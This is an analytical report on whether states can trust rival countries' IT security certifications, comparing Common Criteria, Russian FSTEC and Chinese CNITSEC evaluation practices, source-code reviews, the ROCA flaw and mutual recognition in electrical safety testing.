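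To sell the firewall in China, the company also needs certification or testing against GB 42250. CNCA's certification rules do not list source code among the required documents, and a sample test without source code is poor evidence that a product has no backdoor. Buyers may expect more assurance than this certification can give. In April 2026 a government purchaser in Fujian province sought bids for equipment, including firewalls, that had to hold the certification and be free of vulnerabilities and backdoors.

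| | Arrangement member, EAL 2 | FSTEC, class 4 | CNITSEC, EAL 2 | Chinese certification before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators receive | Product, security target, manuals, basic design, test records | Also module designs, a mathematical model and hardware design code | The same documents as in the first column | Samples, a product description or manual, documents on security capacity |
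| Source code | No | Yes, except some third-party components | No | Not in the minimum requirements |
| What they test | A sample of the developer's tests, their own tests, resistance to basic attacks | Every security module, vulnerabilities, undeclared capabilities, covert channels, hardware | A redesigned sample of the developer's tests, obvious weaknesses, sometimes performance | Compliance with GB 42250 |
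| What the certificate confirms | The product meets its own security target at EAL 2 | The product meets FSTEC's profile for its type and class, and trust level 4 | The product meets the requirements of EAL 2 | The product meets GB 42250 |

The technical argument for recognition is therefore strongest for CNITSEC's voluntary evaluations. It fails for China's certification before sale, which uses a different standard and produces no EAL result that a foreign government could accept.

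The Russian case falls in between, because trust levels cannot be converted into equivalent EALs without distorting one or the other. Trust level 6, the lowest, already requires a design down to individual modules. The international scale first requires this at EAL 4, where it also requires source code, which trust level 6 does not. Trust level 4 requires a formal security model, which the international scale does not require until EAL 6.

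Recognition could still be one-way. Even at level 6, Order No. 76 appears to require at least as much design documentation and testing as EAL 2. A member could in principle treat a Russian certificate as equivalent to at least EAL 2, much as members already count each other's higher certificates as EAL 2 when no collaborative profile applies. Russia could not accept members' certificates in return without giving up the source-code review it considers essential.

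### What the evaluators decide for themselves

Evaluations with the same paperwork can reach different results. At EAL 2, the evaluators choose which of the developer's tests to repeat, which weaknesses to look for and, within limits, how long to keep trying. A tired or inexperienced team can follow every step of the method and still miss a flaw that a better team would find quickly.

Members already differ in how much they leave to this kind of judgement. atsec's *Reflections on Security Assurance*, written from a laboratory's point of view, contrasts compliance testing, in which evaluators check a product against fixed requirements, with an open-ended search for weaknesses. American evaluations consist mostly of compliance testing against approved profiles, while Common Criteria evaluations elsewhere rely more on the open-ended search. American and Indian certificates for similar firewalls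 may therefore reflect rather different work, although both countries use the same standard and recognize each other's certificates.

atsec does not think either approach is simply better. Compliance tests are more objective, so two laboratories are more likely to agree, but they adapt badly to unusual products. An open-ended search can uncover flaws that nobody had written a test for, but it needs more evidence from the developer and more skill from the evaluator. If states want results they can compare across borders, compliance testing has the advantage. If they are worried about hidden functions, as Russia is, they need the open-ended search, which is exactly the part that is hardest to compare.

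The documents that CNITSEC and FSTEC publish can show that a method is compatible with practice elsewhere, but not how well laboratories carry it out. An experiment would reveal more than any comparison of rulebooks. The United States, India, China and Russia could each have a laboratory test the same firewall, containing the same deliberately planted flaws, and compare how many each laboratory found. The laboratories might work harder than usual if they knew about the trial, but large differences would still be informative.

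### Half the products at Echelon

Barabanov and colleagues reported in 2014 that Echelon had found vulnerabilities in half the products it tested under FSTEC's new rules. They added that both Russian and foreign products had vulnerabilities and that the developers fixed every one Echelon found. The 50% figure might suggest that Russian evaluators are unusually thorough.

The figure is one laboratory's count of its own work, and Barabanov and colleagues do not say how many products it covers, so half could mean two out of four or twenty out of forty. They also don't grade the vulnerabilities, so a serious flaw and a minor mistake may count the same. The figure is also little evidence about firewalls, because the new rules they describe covered intrusion detection systems and antivirus software, and FSTEC's new firewall requirements took effect only in December 2016.

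The count also depends on how thoroughly the laboratory searched. A laboratory that never searches, as FSTEC's older documents allowed, will report a count of zero. Taken alone, a low count elsewhere could mean either secure products or a superficial search.

The figure does not show that Russian evaluators caught what Common Criteria laboratories had missed. Echelon did find flaws in foreign products, and some of the foreign companies had been through Common Criteria evaluations before. But Barabanov and colleagues do not say that the flawed products were the ones with earlier certificates, or that Echelon tested the same versions. Access to source code plausibly helped, since it usually does, but the figure does not show that either.

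Russian laboratories might not all do as well. In the same paper, Barabanov and colleagues expected that most would be unable to perform the new tests, because FSTEC had not supplied procedures. In 2014, then, a foreign government would have needed to know which Russian laboratory had tested a product to judge how much assurance the certificate gave.

### Chinese products with members' certificates

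Chinese companies fairly often have their products evaluated inside the Arrangement. On 19 April 2021, the head of Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (2021) signed a certificate for the management software of Huawei's ECC800, a data-centre equipment controller. It confirms that the software "has met the requirements of its Security Target" at EAL 3 with flaw remediation. DEKRA evaluated the software, according to sec-certs' *Huawei ECC800 software management component version V100R021C00SPC100*, an entry in a public collection of certificates. Other members were required to recognize the certificate only at EAL 2 with flaw remediation, and it was archived when it expired in May 2026.

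According to The Financial Express' *Huawei obtains world's first CC EAL4+ security certificate for 5G products* (2020), which reads like a company announcement, Spain also certified the software of Huawei's 5G base stations at EAL 4 with additions in May 2020. That level requires access to source code.

Chinese firewall makers have prepared the same kind of evidence. Hillstone (2022) drafted a security target for its SG-6000 firewalls in October 2021, revised it after a first round of evaluation that December, and finished it in September 2022. Feng and Shen's (2023) security target for Huawei's Eudemon and USG firewalls went through seven rounds of external review after the first draft. These companies would not have to learn a new method if China ever joined the Arrangement, and foreign laboratories evidently can apply the method to Chinese products.

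Some of the work even takes place in China. The testing company Applus+ Laboratories has a Shanghai laboratory that A2LA, an American accreditation body, has accredited to evaluate products by the Common Criteria method. But the Shanghai staff only help clients prepare. Spanish laboratories do the official evaluation, and Spain's certification body issues the certificate.

All of this is good evidence of technical compatibility, but hardly any evidence about whether members could rely on certificates from Chinese authorities, because a Spanish body supervised the laboratory and signed the result in each of these certifications. Spain is accountable to the other members for the quality of that work, and it did not have to rely on CNITSEC's judgement. Companies also choose which products to submit and rarely advertise failures, so a list of Chinese successes does not measure the average quality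 of Chinese products.

Products evaluated under both systems could provide better evidence. If Huawei had the same version of a firewall evaluated at the same level by CNITSEC and by a member, the two technical reports would show whether the evaluators found the same faults. Companies that have done this already have both reports and could share them without an agreement between governments.

### ROCA and the reliability of members' certificates

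Any judgment of whether Chinese or Russian results are good enough should start with the quality of the members' own results. The most damaging case became public in 2017, when researchers discovered ROCA, a flaw in smart card chips that held Common Criteria certificates. The chips generated keys for RSA, a common encryption method, using an unpublished shortcut that the manufacturer had designed itself. The shortcut picked prime numbers from such a restricted set that, for common key lengths, an attacker could work out the private key from the public one.

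A German laboratory, TÜViT, had approved the key generator, and the German certification body, BSI, had issued certificates. The security target falsely stated that the chips generated keys by the standard algorithm, and the evaluation failed to catch this even though key generation was what the customer was buying. Evaluators usually examine smart card chips far more closely than EAL 2 requires, so the case gives reason to doubt that a deeper evaluation would solve the problem.

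Neither BSI nor its French counterpart, ANSSI, withdrew the affected certificates. BSI held that it can withdraw only certificates it issued under a misconception, for example because the developer had submitted wrong evidence. Otherwise, it said, buyers should assume that a certificate loses value as researchers find new attacks, and the vendor can pay for a new evaluation. This view is fair for certificates in general but fits ROCA badly, because the chips already had the weakness when BSI certified them, and the claim about the standard algorithm looks a lot like wrong evidence.

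BSI did plan to require certification reports to state when a product's own cryptography departs from a recommended standard. This would help a careful buyer, but manufacturers would still not have to publish the algorithm, and cryptographers outside the laboratory could not analyse it unless they did.

### Laboratories that vendors pay

Well before ROCA, which could be an isolated miss, a group of computer scientists at Cambridge argued that poor evaluations are a predictable result of who pays for them. Under the American Orange Book, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself. Anderson and Fuloria write in *Certification and Evaluation* that this often took two to three years and that a vendor needed a government sponsor to begin. The Common Criteria gave most of the work to commercial laboratories, which the vendor chooses and pays.

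*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a conflict of interest. Vendors want certificates quickly and cheaply, so they prefer laboratories that ask fewer questions. Laboratories with high standards had complained of losing business as a result. If enough vendors choose laboratories this way, competition lowers standards everywhere.

Recognition between countries can make this worse. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours at the wheel. Britain and Germany thought a French proposal was insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government had to either accept the proposal or criticize the work of a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted the proposal. Anderson and Fuloria are critics of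 the system, but the incentive they describe is real, because a government that questions one evaluation casts doubt on every certificate its own scheme has issued.

Certifiers answer that a government body makes the final decision on every certificate and can revoke the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge these safeguards but consider them weak, since they knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence. They attribute this to authorities' reluctance to punish local laboratories. Given the flaws they found in evaluated products, that seems more likely than that no laboratory had deserved to lose its licence.

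Their most vivid example is less conclusive than it looks. British shops used card terminals that vendors advertised as having passed Common Criteria evaluation. According to the Protection Profile, tampering with one should have cost an attacker at least $25,000. The researchers tampered with one model by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs.

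GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that then ran the national scheme, replied that it had never certified the terminals. According to Anderson and Fuloria, a licensed laboratory had evaluated them for the banks' trade association, which kept both the report and the laboratory's name secret. GCHQ's reply is correct, and it supports the certifiers' case, because the laboratory failed when no government body was checking its work. But this defence does not apply to ROCA, because BSI took part throughout.

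The same incentives exist in Russia, where the applicant also pays and laboratories also compete for work. These incentives are weaker at CNITSEC. A developer that wants a CNITSEC certificate cannot get one elsewhere, and CNITSEC's 2017 white paper allows it to charge for retests, so leniency would earn it nothing. The lack of competitors also means that no other laboratory's results can expose poor work, but the Cambridge criticism still applies more to the Arrangement's members than to CNITSEC.

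Members still accept German certificates after ROCA, so they cannot reasonably demand that a Chinese or Russian scheme never miss a flaw. They can, however, demand the openness that made it possible to trace the mistake, since outsiders could look up which claims TÜViT had checked and who had signed the certificates. CNITSEC promises to publish the names of products that pass, but its white paper does not mention publishing security targets or certification reports. Without those, a foreign buyer could not tell whether CNITSEC had evaluated a whole firewall or just its software.

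## Whether a rival's evaluator can be trusted with what an evaluation reveals

A government has two reasons to fear a rival state's evaluators. The evaluators might certify a product they know to be insecure, and buyers who relied on the certificate would install it. Or they might evaluate a product honestly, find a flaw, and report it to their country's hackers instead of the supplier.

If Washington accepted Chinese certificates, American buyers would be exposed to false ones. But if Beijing accepted American certificates, American suppliers would have less reason to show CNITSEC their products, so it would have less to exploit. A deeper evaluation, such as one that includes reading the source code, lowers the risk of a false certificate but gives the evaluator more information it could exploit.

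### How much a certificate tells its reader

A false or careless certificate gives a buyer little reason to trust a product, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a buyer is looking at 200 firewalls, half of them secure, and cannot tell which. A strict certification body passes 95 of the 100 secure firewalls and 10 of the 100 insecure ones. Since 95 of the 105 firewalls it certifies are secure, its certificate raises the buyer's confidence from 50% to about 90%. A lax body passes 95 secure firewalls and 80 insecure ones, so its certificate raises the buyer's confidence only from 50% to about 54% (95 out of 175).

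More generally, if a body passes a share *s* of secure products and a share *f* of insecure ones, a buyer who is 50% confident that a product is secure should become *s*/(*s* + *f*) confident once the body certifies it. Both bodies here pass the same share of secure products, so their certificates justify different levels of confidence only because one passes insecure products more often. A foreign buyer seldom knows how often a body does this. If the buyer thinks the body is equally likely to be the strict one or the lax one, a certificate raises confidence to about 68%. Shadow certifications and peer assessments help other governments find out whether a body is strict or lax.

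A refusal to certify can be informative even when a certificate is not. The lax body rejects 5 secure firewalls and 20 insecure ones, so 80% of the firewalls it rejects are insecure. Foreign buyers would have good reason to believe a Chinese body that refused to certify a Chinese firewall, since it would have no obvious motive to invent a fault. If it refused an American firewall, they would wonder whether it was protecting local industry.

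These averages don't capture selective dishonesty. Suppose the strict body does its work properly but also passes one more insecure firewall because its country's intelligence service has asked it to. The share of secure products among those it certifies falls from 90.5% to 89.6%, a change no outsider would notice. Yet that firewall could protect a foreign ministry. A good track record is therefore better evidence of competence than of honesty in the few cases where a state has a strong reason to lie.

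A buyer who doubts a certified product can test it again, but a supplier may never learn that an evaluator found a flaw and kept quiet about it. Nor can the supplier make the evaluator forget what the evaluation revealed.

### Source-code reviews for the Russian market

The best-documented dispute over whether evaluators exploit what they learn concerns Russia's search for undeclared capabilities, which requires access to source code. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) found that FSTEC had reviewed source code for 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and for 28 in the following three years. The FSB also demanded reviews. Companies that refused a review risked indefinite delay or rejection.

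| Company | Response to Russian reviews | Safeguard or limit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Agreed | Facilities under its own control, with strict procedures |
| SAP | Agreed | A secure SAP facility in Germany |
| Cisco | Agreed, according to a person familiar with the matter | Generally shows regulators only small parts of its code, after checking them for vulnerabilities |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | Agreed | Its own research centre outside Russia, under close supervision |
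| McAfee | Agreed, then stopped in 2017 | Company premises in the United States, where reviewers could not copy code |
| Symantec | Stopped in 2016 | Refused all source-code reviews that governments required for market entry |

Six current and former American officials told Reuters they were suspicious of Russia's motives for expanding the reviews. The increase followed the annexation of Crimea in 2014, when relations with the West collapsed. But FSTEC's new certification rules had already made a search for vulnerabilities compulsory. The number of reviews would have risen even if Russia had no new interest in spying, so the increase alone is weak evidence of Russia's motives.

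Symantec decided not to use outside testers that had ties to a foreign state or earned most of their revenue from government-mandated security testing. A spokeswoman said one laboratory "didn't meet our bar" for independence, though the company did not believe Russia had tried to hack its products. Symantec gave up most of its Russian business as a result. A laboratory in any country that earns most of its revenue from compulsory certification would also fail the revenue test.

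Echelon, the Moscow laboratory, was among the testers Symantec stopped using. Its website displayed medals from the Defence Ministry and sometimes called its chief executive, Alexey Markov, the head of a ministry attestation centre. Markov replied that Echelon was private and independent, that the title referred only to its role as an outside tester, and that the medals were insignificant. He said its engineers worked in laboratories that the suppliers controlled, where they could not alter or transfer software. FSTEC said its reviews followed international practice.

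The case of ArcSight, HPE software that the Pentagon used to guard its networks, caused the most alarm in Washington. According to a Reuters report carried by Fortune (2017), which cited Russian records and people with direct knowledge, Echelon had reviewed ArcSight's code for FSTEC. Such a review could benefit Russian buyers, but any flaw that Echelon found and kept secret would endanger the Pentagon, which had no say in the arrangement.

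Suppliers soon became more cautious. Reuters' *McAfee's Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017) reported in October that McAfee had barred outside companies, including Echelon, from reviewing its code for governments. McAfee said it had no evidence that the reviews had caused a security problem. Micro Focus, the British company that had just bought ArcSight, planned to restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive to approve them.

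None of the officials who spoke to Reuters could name a hack that a source-code review had made possible. This is limited reassurance, because attackers do not reveal how they learned of the flaws they exploit, and officials who knew of such a hack might have been unable to say so. Still, the case against the Russian reviews rests on opportunity and motive, not on a demonstrated theft.

### The American disclosure law

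Congress responded in August 2018 by passing a defence spending law that made suppliers disclose the reviews. Senator Jeanne Shaheen drafted the provision after the Reuters investigation. According to VOA's *Congress Passes Bill Forcing Tech Companies To Disclose Foreign Software Probes*, suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon if countries such as Russia or China had examined software they sold to the military. They would also have to resolve any resulting security risk to the Pentagon's satisfaction or lose the contract.

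The Pentagon took more than six years to propose detailed contracting rules. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) proposes three disclosures. A supplier would have to report whether, since 12 August 2013, it has let any foreign government review non-commercial code developed for the Pentagon, or agreed to do so. For other products that the Pentagon uses or plans to use, it would have to report only source-code reviews by governments on an official list. It would also have to report certain export licences it holds or has sought for products containing custom code.

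Open-source software is exempt because anyone can already read it. Ordinary commercial products are covered, even in the smallest purchases. The Pentagon estimated that about 4,100 companies win relevant contracts in a typical year.

Congress thus distinguished between countries as well as between kinds of review. If a German laboratory reads the source code of a commercial firewall for an EAL 4 certificate, the supplier presumably has nothing to report, because the list is meant for states that the Pentagon considers a cyber risk. The supplier would have to disclose the same examination by a laboratory working for FSTEC.

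The law also creates a database of reviewed software that other agencies can search and the public can ask to see. The database helps an agency that uses the software decide what to replace or watch more closely, but it can't show whether a reviewer found anything. The Software Alliance, an industry group, worried that companies might have to choose between American and foreign markets. That would hurt a supplier even if the foreign evaluator had done nothing wrong.

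VOA also cited procurement experts who said that the US military usually did not require a comparable source-code review before buying software. This weakens the American position somewhat, since a Russian laboratory may have examined some American products more closely than the Pentagon had.

### CNITSEC and the Ministry of State Security

Echelon is a private company with military customers. CNITSEC's connection to Chinese intelligence is much closer, although the centre has never officially acknowledged it. There is strong evidence that CNITSEC is, or at least was, part of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service.

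*Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) says that CNITSEC belonged to the ministry's 13th Bureau until a reorganization around 2018. It identifies that bureau as the Science and Technology Bureau and says its work included offensive and defensive cyber research. *BIETA*, Thorne's Recorded Future study of another institute linked to the ministry, reports that Wu Shizhong directed CNITSEC from 2005 to 2013 and in 2009 also headed the ministry's Science and Technology Bureau. The two accounts are consistent but not fully independent, because Thorne thanks Joske for help with the research.

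Kozy (2022) still called CNITSEC the ministry's 13th Bureau in testimony to an American congressional commission. Joske and Jeon report that this number now belongs to the counterespionage bureau, and they found no public evidence of where the ministry's cyber work sits today. CNITSEC's past organizational link to the ministry is therefore better established than its current one.

Intelligence ties matter most if the centre uses what it learns for attacks. Kozy told the commission that CNITSEC's role in China's vulnerability research had given the ministry better exploits (tools that take advantage of flaws). But that research covers much more than the products suppliers submit for evaluation.

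An older allegation concerns Windows source code, which Microsoft let CNITSEC see in 2003 under its Government Security Program, meant to help governments secure the system. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2010), the agreement also gave Topsec, a Chinese security company, access to the code. In a leaked cable from June 2009, American diplomats reported a suspicion that China may have used this access to develop attacks on Windows, according to The Register's *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'* (2010). Neither news report identifies an attack that depended on the code.

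The most specific evidence comes from the national vulnerability database, which CNITSEC runs. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), also of Recorded Future, found that the database generally published known flaws sooner than its American counterpart. They then studied 300 exceptions and concluded that the ministry probably assessed serious flaws for its own use before the database published them. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* found that the original publication dates of at least 267 of the delayed entries had been changed after that report appeared.

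Recorded Future treats the changes as implicit confirmation that the ministry was screening flaws. That goes a little too far, because an agency embarrassed by slow work might also rewrite the dates. But an agency with an innocent explanation could have given it, and altering so many records makes the suspicion more plausible. The alterations also damage trust in CNITSEC as a record-keeper, which matters because it issues certificates.

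In June 2017 CNITSEC's chief engineer, Wang Jun, confirmed that the government had authorized it to conduct national security reviews under the new Cybersecurity Law, and said that professional third parties would carry out such reviews. Recorded Future's *China's Cybersecurity Law Gives the Ministry of State Security Unprecedented New Powers* objects that an office of the Ministry of State Security can hardly be a third party. The objection is fair if the question is whether CNITSEC is independent of the Chinese state, but it does not address CNITSEC's narrower claim to be independent of sellers.

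### What FSTEC publishes

Recorded Future did the same kind of analysis on FSTEC's database and got rather different results. By March 2018 FSTEC had published 11,036 vulnerabilities, about 10% of those in the American database. But of the 49 vulnerabilities that Recorded Future counted Russian state hackers exploiting over four years, FSTEC had published 30, or 61%.

The 61% figure is less incriminating than it looks. An agency that wanted to preserve flaws for its country's hackers would presumably publish a smaller share of them than of flaws in general, but FSTEC published a much larger share. Hackers also prefer widely used software, which a defender has good reason to cover. For example, FSTEC was already publishing nearly half of all known Adobe flaws.

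This pattern fits FSTEC's stated purpose for its database, which is mainly to cover threats to government systems and to control systems at critical facilities. FSTEC does not claim that the database is complete. Recorded Future found no evidence that FSTEC weighed publication against offensive needs. It concluded with high confidence that the database set a baseline for government security and gave FSTEC legitimate cover for inspecting foreign technology.

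That confidence seems too high. Recorded Future reached its conclusion partly by ruling out a staff shortage, because FSTEC had 1,111 employees while the American laboratory that runs the equivalent database had about 400 scientific and technical staff. But 886 of FSTEC's employees worked in regional offices, mostly on protecting state systems and countering foreign intelligence. FSTEC may have had too few people to run a fuller database.

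A more serious limitation of both databases for the problem of recognition is that researchers can compare publication dates only for flaws that somebody has made public. A flaw that an evaluator found in confidential source code and kept secret would never appear in the data. The Chinese delays are evidence that intelligence officers influence what CNITSEC publishes, and the Russian figures contain no comparable warning sign, but neither dataset can show what happens to flaws found during product evaluations.

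### Intelligence agencies inside the Arrangement

The United States, Spain and Greece participate in the Recognition Arrangement through intelligence establishments. The Common Criteria Portal lists Canada's scheme under the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, and the British contact is at the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. These organizations also have an interest in flaws in other people's equipment.

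In its criticism of CNITSEC, Recorded Future acknowledges that the NSA knew of vulnerabilities but did not report them to Microsoft until a group called the Shadow Brokers had obtained the tools built on them. It says the American system differs from China's because the NSA does not run the national vulnerability database, and so could not remove the entries, and because American intelligence agencies are not allowed to use the database's unpublished research.

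This separation matters for the database, which a civilian agency runs, but it does not help with product evaluation, because the American certification scheme shares the NSA's address at Fort Meade. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what would stop American evaluators from telling colleagues in the same complex about a flaw. American officials would have to answer by describing internal rules that the Chinese official cannot inspect.

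Members seem to tolerate the arrangement partly because it requires so little of them. Recognition lets suppliers choose who sees their secrets. A French supplier that distrusts the NSA can have its product evaluated in France, and the United States should recognize the certificate up to the agreed level.

Several members are also military allies that share intelligence, so a betrayal would risk much more than a certification agreement, which makes exploitation less attractive but not impossible. Members also do not have to involve an intelligence agency. The Netherlands has a company, TrustCB, operate its scheme, and Turkey uses its standards institution. China could make a similar change if it wanted to reassure foreign suppliers, though they would still have to believe that the new body's findings did not reach the ministry.

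### Alliances and betrayal

Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, attributed the standard's difficulties in becoming global to its rigid framework, rapid technological change and the increasing militarization of cyberspace. The article's subtitle is "Trust, Alliances, and Potential Betrayal". The concern behind it, that trust in certificates follows alliances and may fail in a conflict, can be reconstructed as an argument with four premises, although Kallberg may have connected the points differently:

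1. A foreign buyer cannot easily repeat an evaluation, so it has to rely on the good faith of the state behind the certificate.
2. States expect good faith from allies, whose interests they share, and much less from rivals.
3. If states fight through computer networks, a hidden flaw in an opponent's equipment becomes a weapon, so a certifying state may gain by concealing it.
4. Equipment stays in service for years, but political relations can change within weeks.

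If these premises are right, recognition works among friends in peacetime and may fail in a conflict, when buyers most need reliable equipment.

Buyers depend somewhat less on the issuing state's good faith than the argument assumes, because they can test products themselves and outside researchers sometimes expose bad evaluations. Researchers did so with the ROCA flaw, but only after the affected chips were in use. Independent testing therefore makes it riskier for a state to issue a false certificate, but it may not expose the certificate before the product is in use.

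Pakistan, represented in the Arrangement by its Ministry of Defence, has agreed to recognize India's certificates. This is a limited counterexample to the idea that trust follows alliances, because Pakistan need not buy anything that India has certified. Rivals can evidently accept a shared rule when it commits them to little. Deeper recognition has followed political ties more closely, since the states that agreed to accept each other's certificates at higher levels were all European.

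A state would also be unlikely to gain by abusing its certification scheme. If others discovered a deliberately false certificate, they would distrust every certificate from the same body, including those the state's own exporters need. This is a strong deterrent in peacetime. But a government at war might willingly give up its exporters' certificates for access to an enemy's network, so the deterrent is weakest in the situation the argument is about.

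The premise about changing relations has held up best. When Western suppliers left Russia in 2022, buyers there lost support for their equipment even if its certificates were accurate. A recognition agreement between rivals would therefore need to cover what happens to equipment already in use when relations break down, which checking evaluators' honesty would not settle.

### Clean rooms and transparency centres

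Suppliers have mostly tried to limit exploitation by using clean rooms. The supplier chooses the building and the computers, and supervises the evaluators while they read the code. The evaluators cannot copy, change or remove it. This prevents the most damaging outcome, in which a foreign agency obtains the whole program and can search it for years with as many people and tools as it likes.

A clean room cannot stop an evaluator from remembering a flaw. A serious vulnerability may consist of one missing check in one function, which a good engineer could describe from memory after leaving the room. HPE's assurance that no code left its premises therefore addressed only part of the concern.

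Restrictions also make the evaluation less useful. Reuters reported that Cisco checked its code for exploitable vulnerabilities before showing it to regulators, a prudent step that may also improve the product. But an evaluator who sees only selected parts of the code cannot rule out a backdoor elsewhere. The evaluator must also confirm that the code in the room is the code in the product, for instance by building the program there and comparing checksums with the version on sale. If the program is built on the supplier's computers, a suspicious government may not believe the result.

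Location has become another obstacle. McAfee's reviews took place in the United States and SAP's in Germany. FSTEC's Order No. 55 has since ruled out tests abroad. A supplier can still build its own secure room in Russia, but its staff and equipment would be within reach of the Russian authorities.

A transparency centre is a permanent clean room, run by the supplier, where governments or customers can examine code and documents by appointment under the same rules for each visitor. Microsoft's Government Security Program shows why a supplier might want to offer such access on its own terms. The later suspicions about CNITSEC and Topsec show the weakness of this arrangement, since a supplier that chooses its visitors still cannot control what they do with what they learn.

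These centres are more useful for resolving doubts about existing code than about future updates. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened several after the US government banned its products from federal systems, but the ban remained.

A supplier could also test whether evaluators report what they find by planting a harmless but convincing flaw in the code it shows them and leaving it out of the product it sells. If the evaluators reported the flaw, that would be some evidence of their skill and honesty. If they did not, they might have missed it or kept it secret, and a later attempt to exploit that exact flaw would strongly suggest that they had kept it secret. The test would fail if the evaluators compared the code with the product on sale, as careful evaluators should. A state that wanted to pass could also report the easy flaws and conceal a valuable one.

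## When rival states have accepted each other's tests or inspections

Even if clean rooms and transparency centres cannot fully protect a supplier, some rival states accept each other's findings, mostly on matters less sensitive than a defence ministry's firewall. When the stakes were as high as nuclear weapons, they sent inspectors instead of accepting certificates.

### India and Pakistan as fellow members

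Pakistan has to recognize the certificates that India's electronics ministry issues, but India has none to recognize in return because Pakistan doesn't issue any, according to the Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *International Partners*. India was itself only a consuming member until September 2013. By then it had run its certification scheme for five or six years, according to Deccan Herald's *India gets authorizing nation status*.

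India and Pakistan have both remained members of the Common Criteria arrangement despite armed conflict between them. After gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam in Kashmir in April 2025, India banned all goods from or passing through Pakistan, the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported. The two countries fought for four days that May. The Common Criteria Portal still lists both as members. In April 2026, a members' meeting in Tokyo confirmed India as chair of the Common Criteria Development Board until 2028, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026). An Indian official therefore leads the technical work of an arrangement that includes Pakistan's defence ministry.

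None of this shows that either country relies on the other's security findings. Even before the ban, India imported almost nothing from Pakistan, so it had few Pakistani products to judge. PSU Watch's *Pahalgam terror attack* puts those imports at only $420,000 from April 2024 to January 2025, in goods such as figs, herbs, chemicals and pink salt. India's exports to Pakistan were worth about $448 million, but that total doesn't show whether they included any certified IT products. Trade figures can't settle the question anyway, because a European company could have its firewall certified in India and then sell it in Pakistan.

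Pakistan's rules suggest that it does not want to depend on foreign certificates. From June 2028 it will ban making, storing or selling products that claim cryptographic or cybersecurity functions unless they meet the Pakistan Security Standards, according to Profit's *Pakistan makes adoption of national cybersecurity standards mandatory for all sectors* (2025). The deadline for new defence purchases was December 2025. The government developed these standards domestically but aligned them with ISO/IEC 15408, much as China and Russia built national schemes around the same text.

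Business Recorder reported that the authorities were urging suppliers to seek certification through accredited laboratories. Common Criteria Pakistan Lab in Islamabad, which appears in the Pakistan National Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Scope of Common Criteria Pakistan Lab* (2025), could do this work. If Pakistan ever became an issuing member, India would have to decide whether to rely on its rival's evaluators.

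Pakistan's promise carries little risk because the Arrangement covers only low assurance levels, makes an exception for classified information and leaves each member free not to buy certified products. Pakistani suppliers also do not have to show India any documents. Pakistan made its promise to a group of states, which is probably easier to defend at home than a bilateral agreement with India would be.

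### Electrical safety

Rivals rely on each other's tests far more often for electrical products. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, runs a system, IECEE, through which national certification bodies use each other's test results. The system has 53 member countries and issues more than 120,000 certificates a year, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *40 Years of IECEE*.

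A Chinese manufacturer of power supplies, for example, can have a sample tested at a laboratory that works with a Chinese certification body. That body issues a certificate and a test report, which the manufacturer takes to a certification body in another country. If the second body is satisfied, it can grant its own mark without repeating the tests. Countries also declare where their national standards differ from the international ones, so the first laboratory can test for those differences too.

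IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) explains that members assess the competence of each other's laboratories and certification bodies, which gives them confidence in the results. China therefore already accepts foreign assessment of its certifiers for electrical safety, by much the same method that the Recognition Arrangement uses.

China has belonged to the scheme since 1990 and has a vote, according to IECEE's *CNCA*. Its representative is CNCA, the agency that proposed compulsory security certification for 13 product types in 2007. The China Quality Certification Centre (CQC), one of the country's certification bodies, lets companies exchange a foreign certificate from the scheme for a Chinese one, or a Chinese one for an international one, according to CQC's *IECEE-CB Certification*.

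IECEE still listed Russia as a voting member in September 2025. In November 2025, IECEE's *National Certification Bodies* included seven Chinese bodies, five American ones, and one each from Russia and Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine therefore belonged to the same testing system while at war, though membership does not prove that they used each other's reports. Russia's participation may also have become partly a formality, since every entry in its list of national differences dates from July 2010, whereas China updated most of its entries in 2024.

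The United States takes part without automatically accepting foreign certificates. Its workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires certain equipment to be certified by approved private laboratories. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995) let these laboratories use evaluations from IECEE members on strict conditions. The American laboratory had to be able to do the tests itself and stayed responsible for the result. It also had to physically examine each product, check that the foreign body had applied any special American requirements, and keep records showing that the body was still competent.

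OSHA has since revised its policies for these laboratories, so the details may have changed. But the 1995 rules were a useful compromise between accepting a certificate and ignoring it. An American laboratory could use a Chinese report as evidence, which avoided most repeat testing, and still make the final decision itself.

American law also takes reciprocity into account. When a foreign laboratory applies for OSHA's approval, the federal regulation *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (eCFR) requires the agency to consider whether that laboratory's government accepts American test results and gives American laboratories access to its own approval system. The rule does not require identical treatment, but a government that shuts out American laboratories weakens the case for approving its own.

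A safety test is easier to accept than a security evaluation partly because it reveals little. The laboratory tests a finished product that a foreign intelligence service could buy in a shop. It measures how hot the product gets, whether current leaks through the casing and what happens when a component fails. The manufacturer may have to supply circuit diagrams or a parts list, which might interest a competitor, but knowing what voltage a kettle's insulation withstands does not help anyone break into a network.

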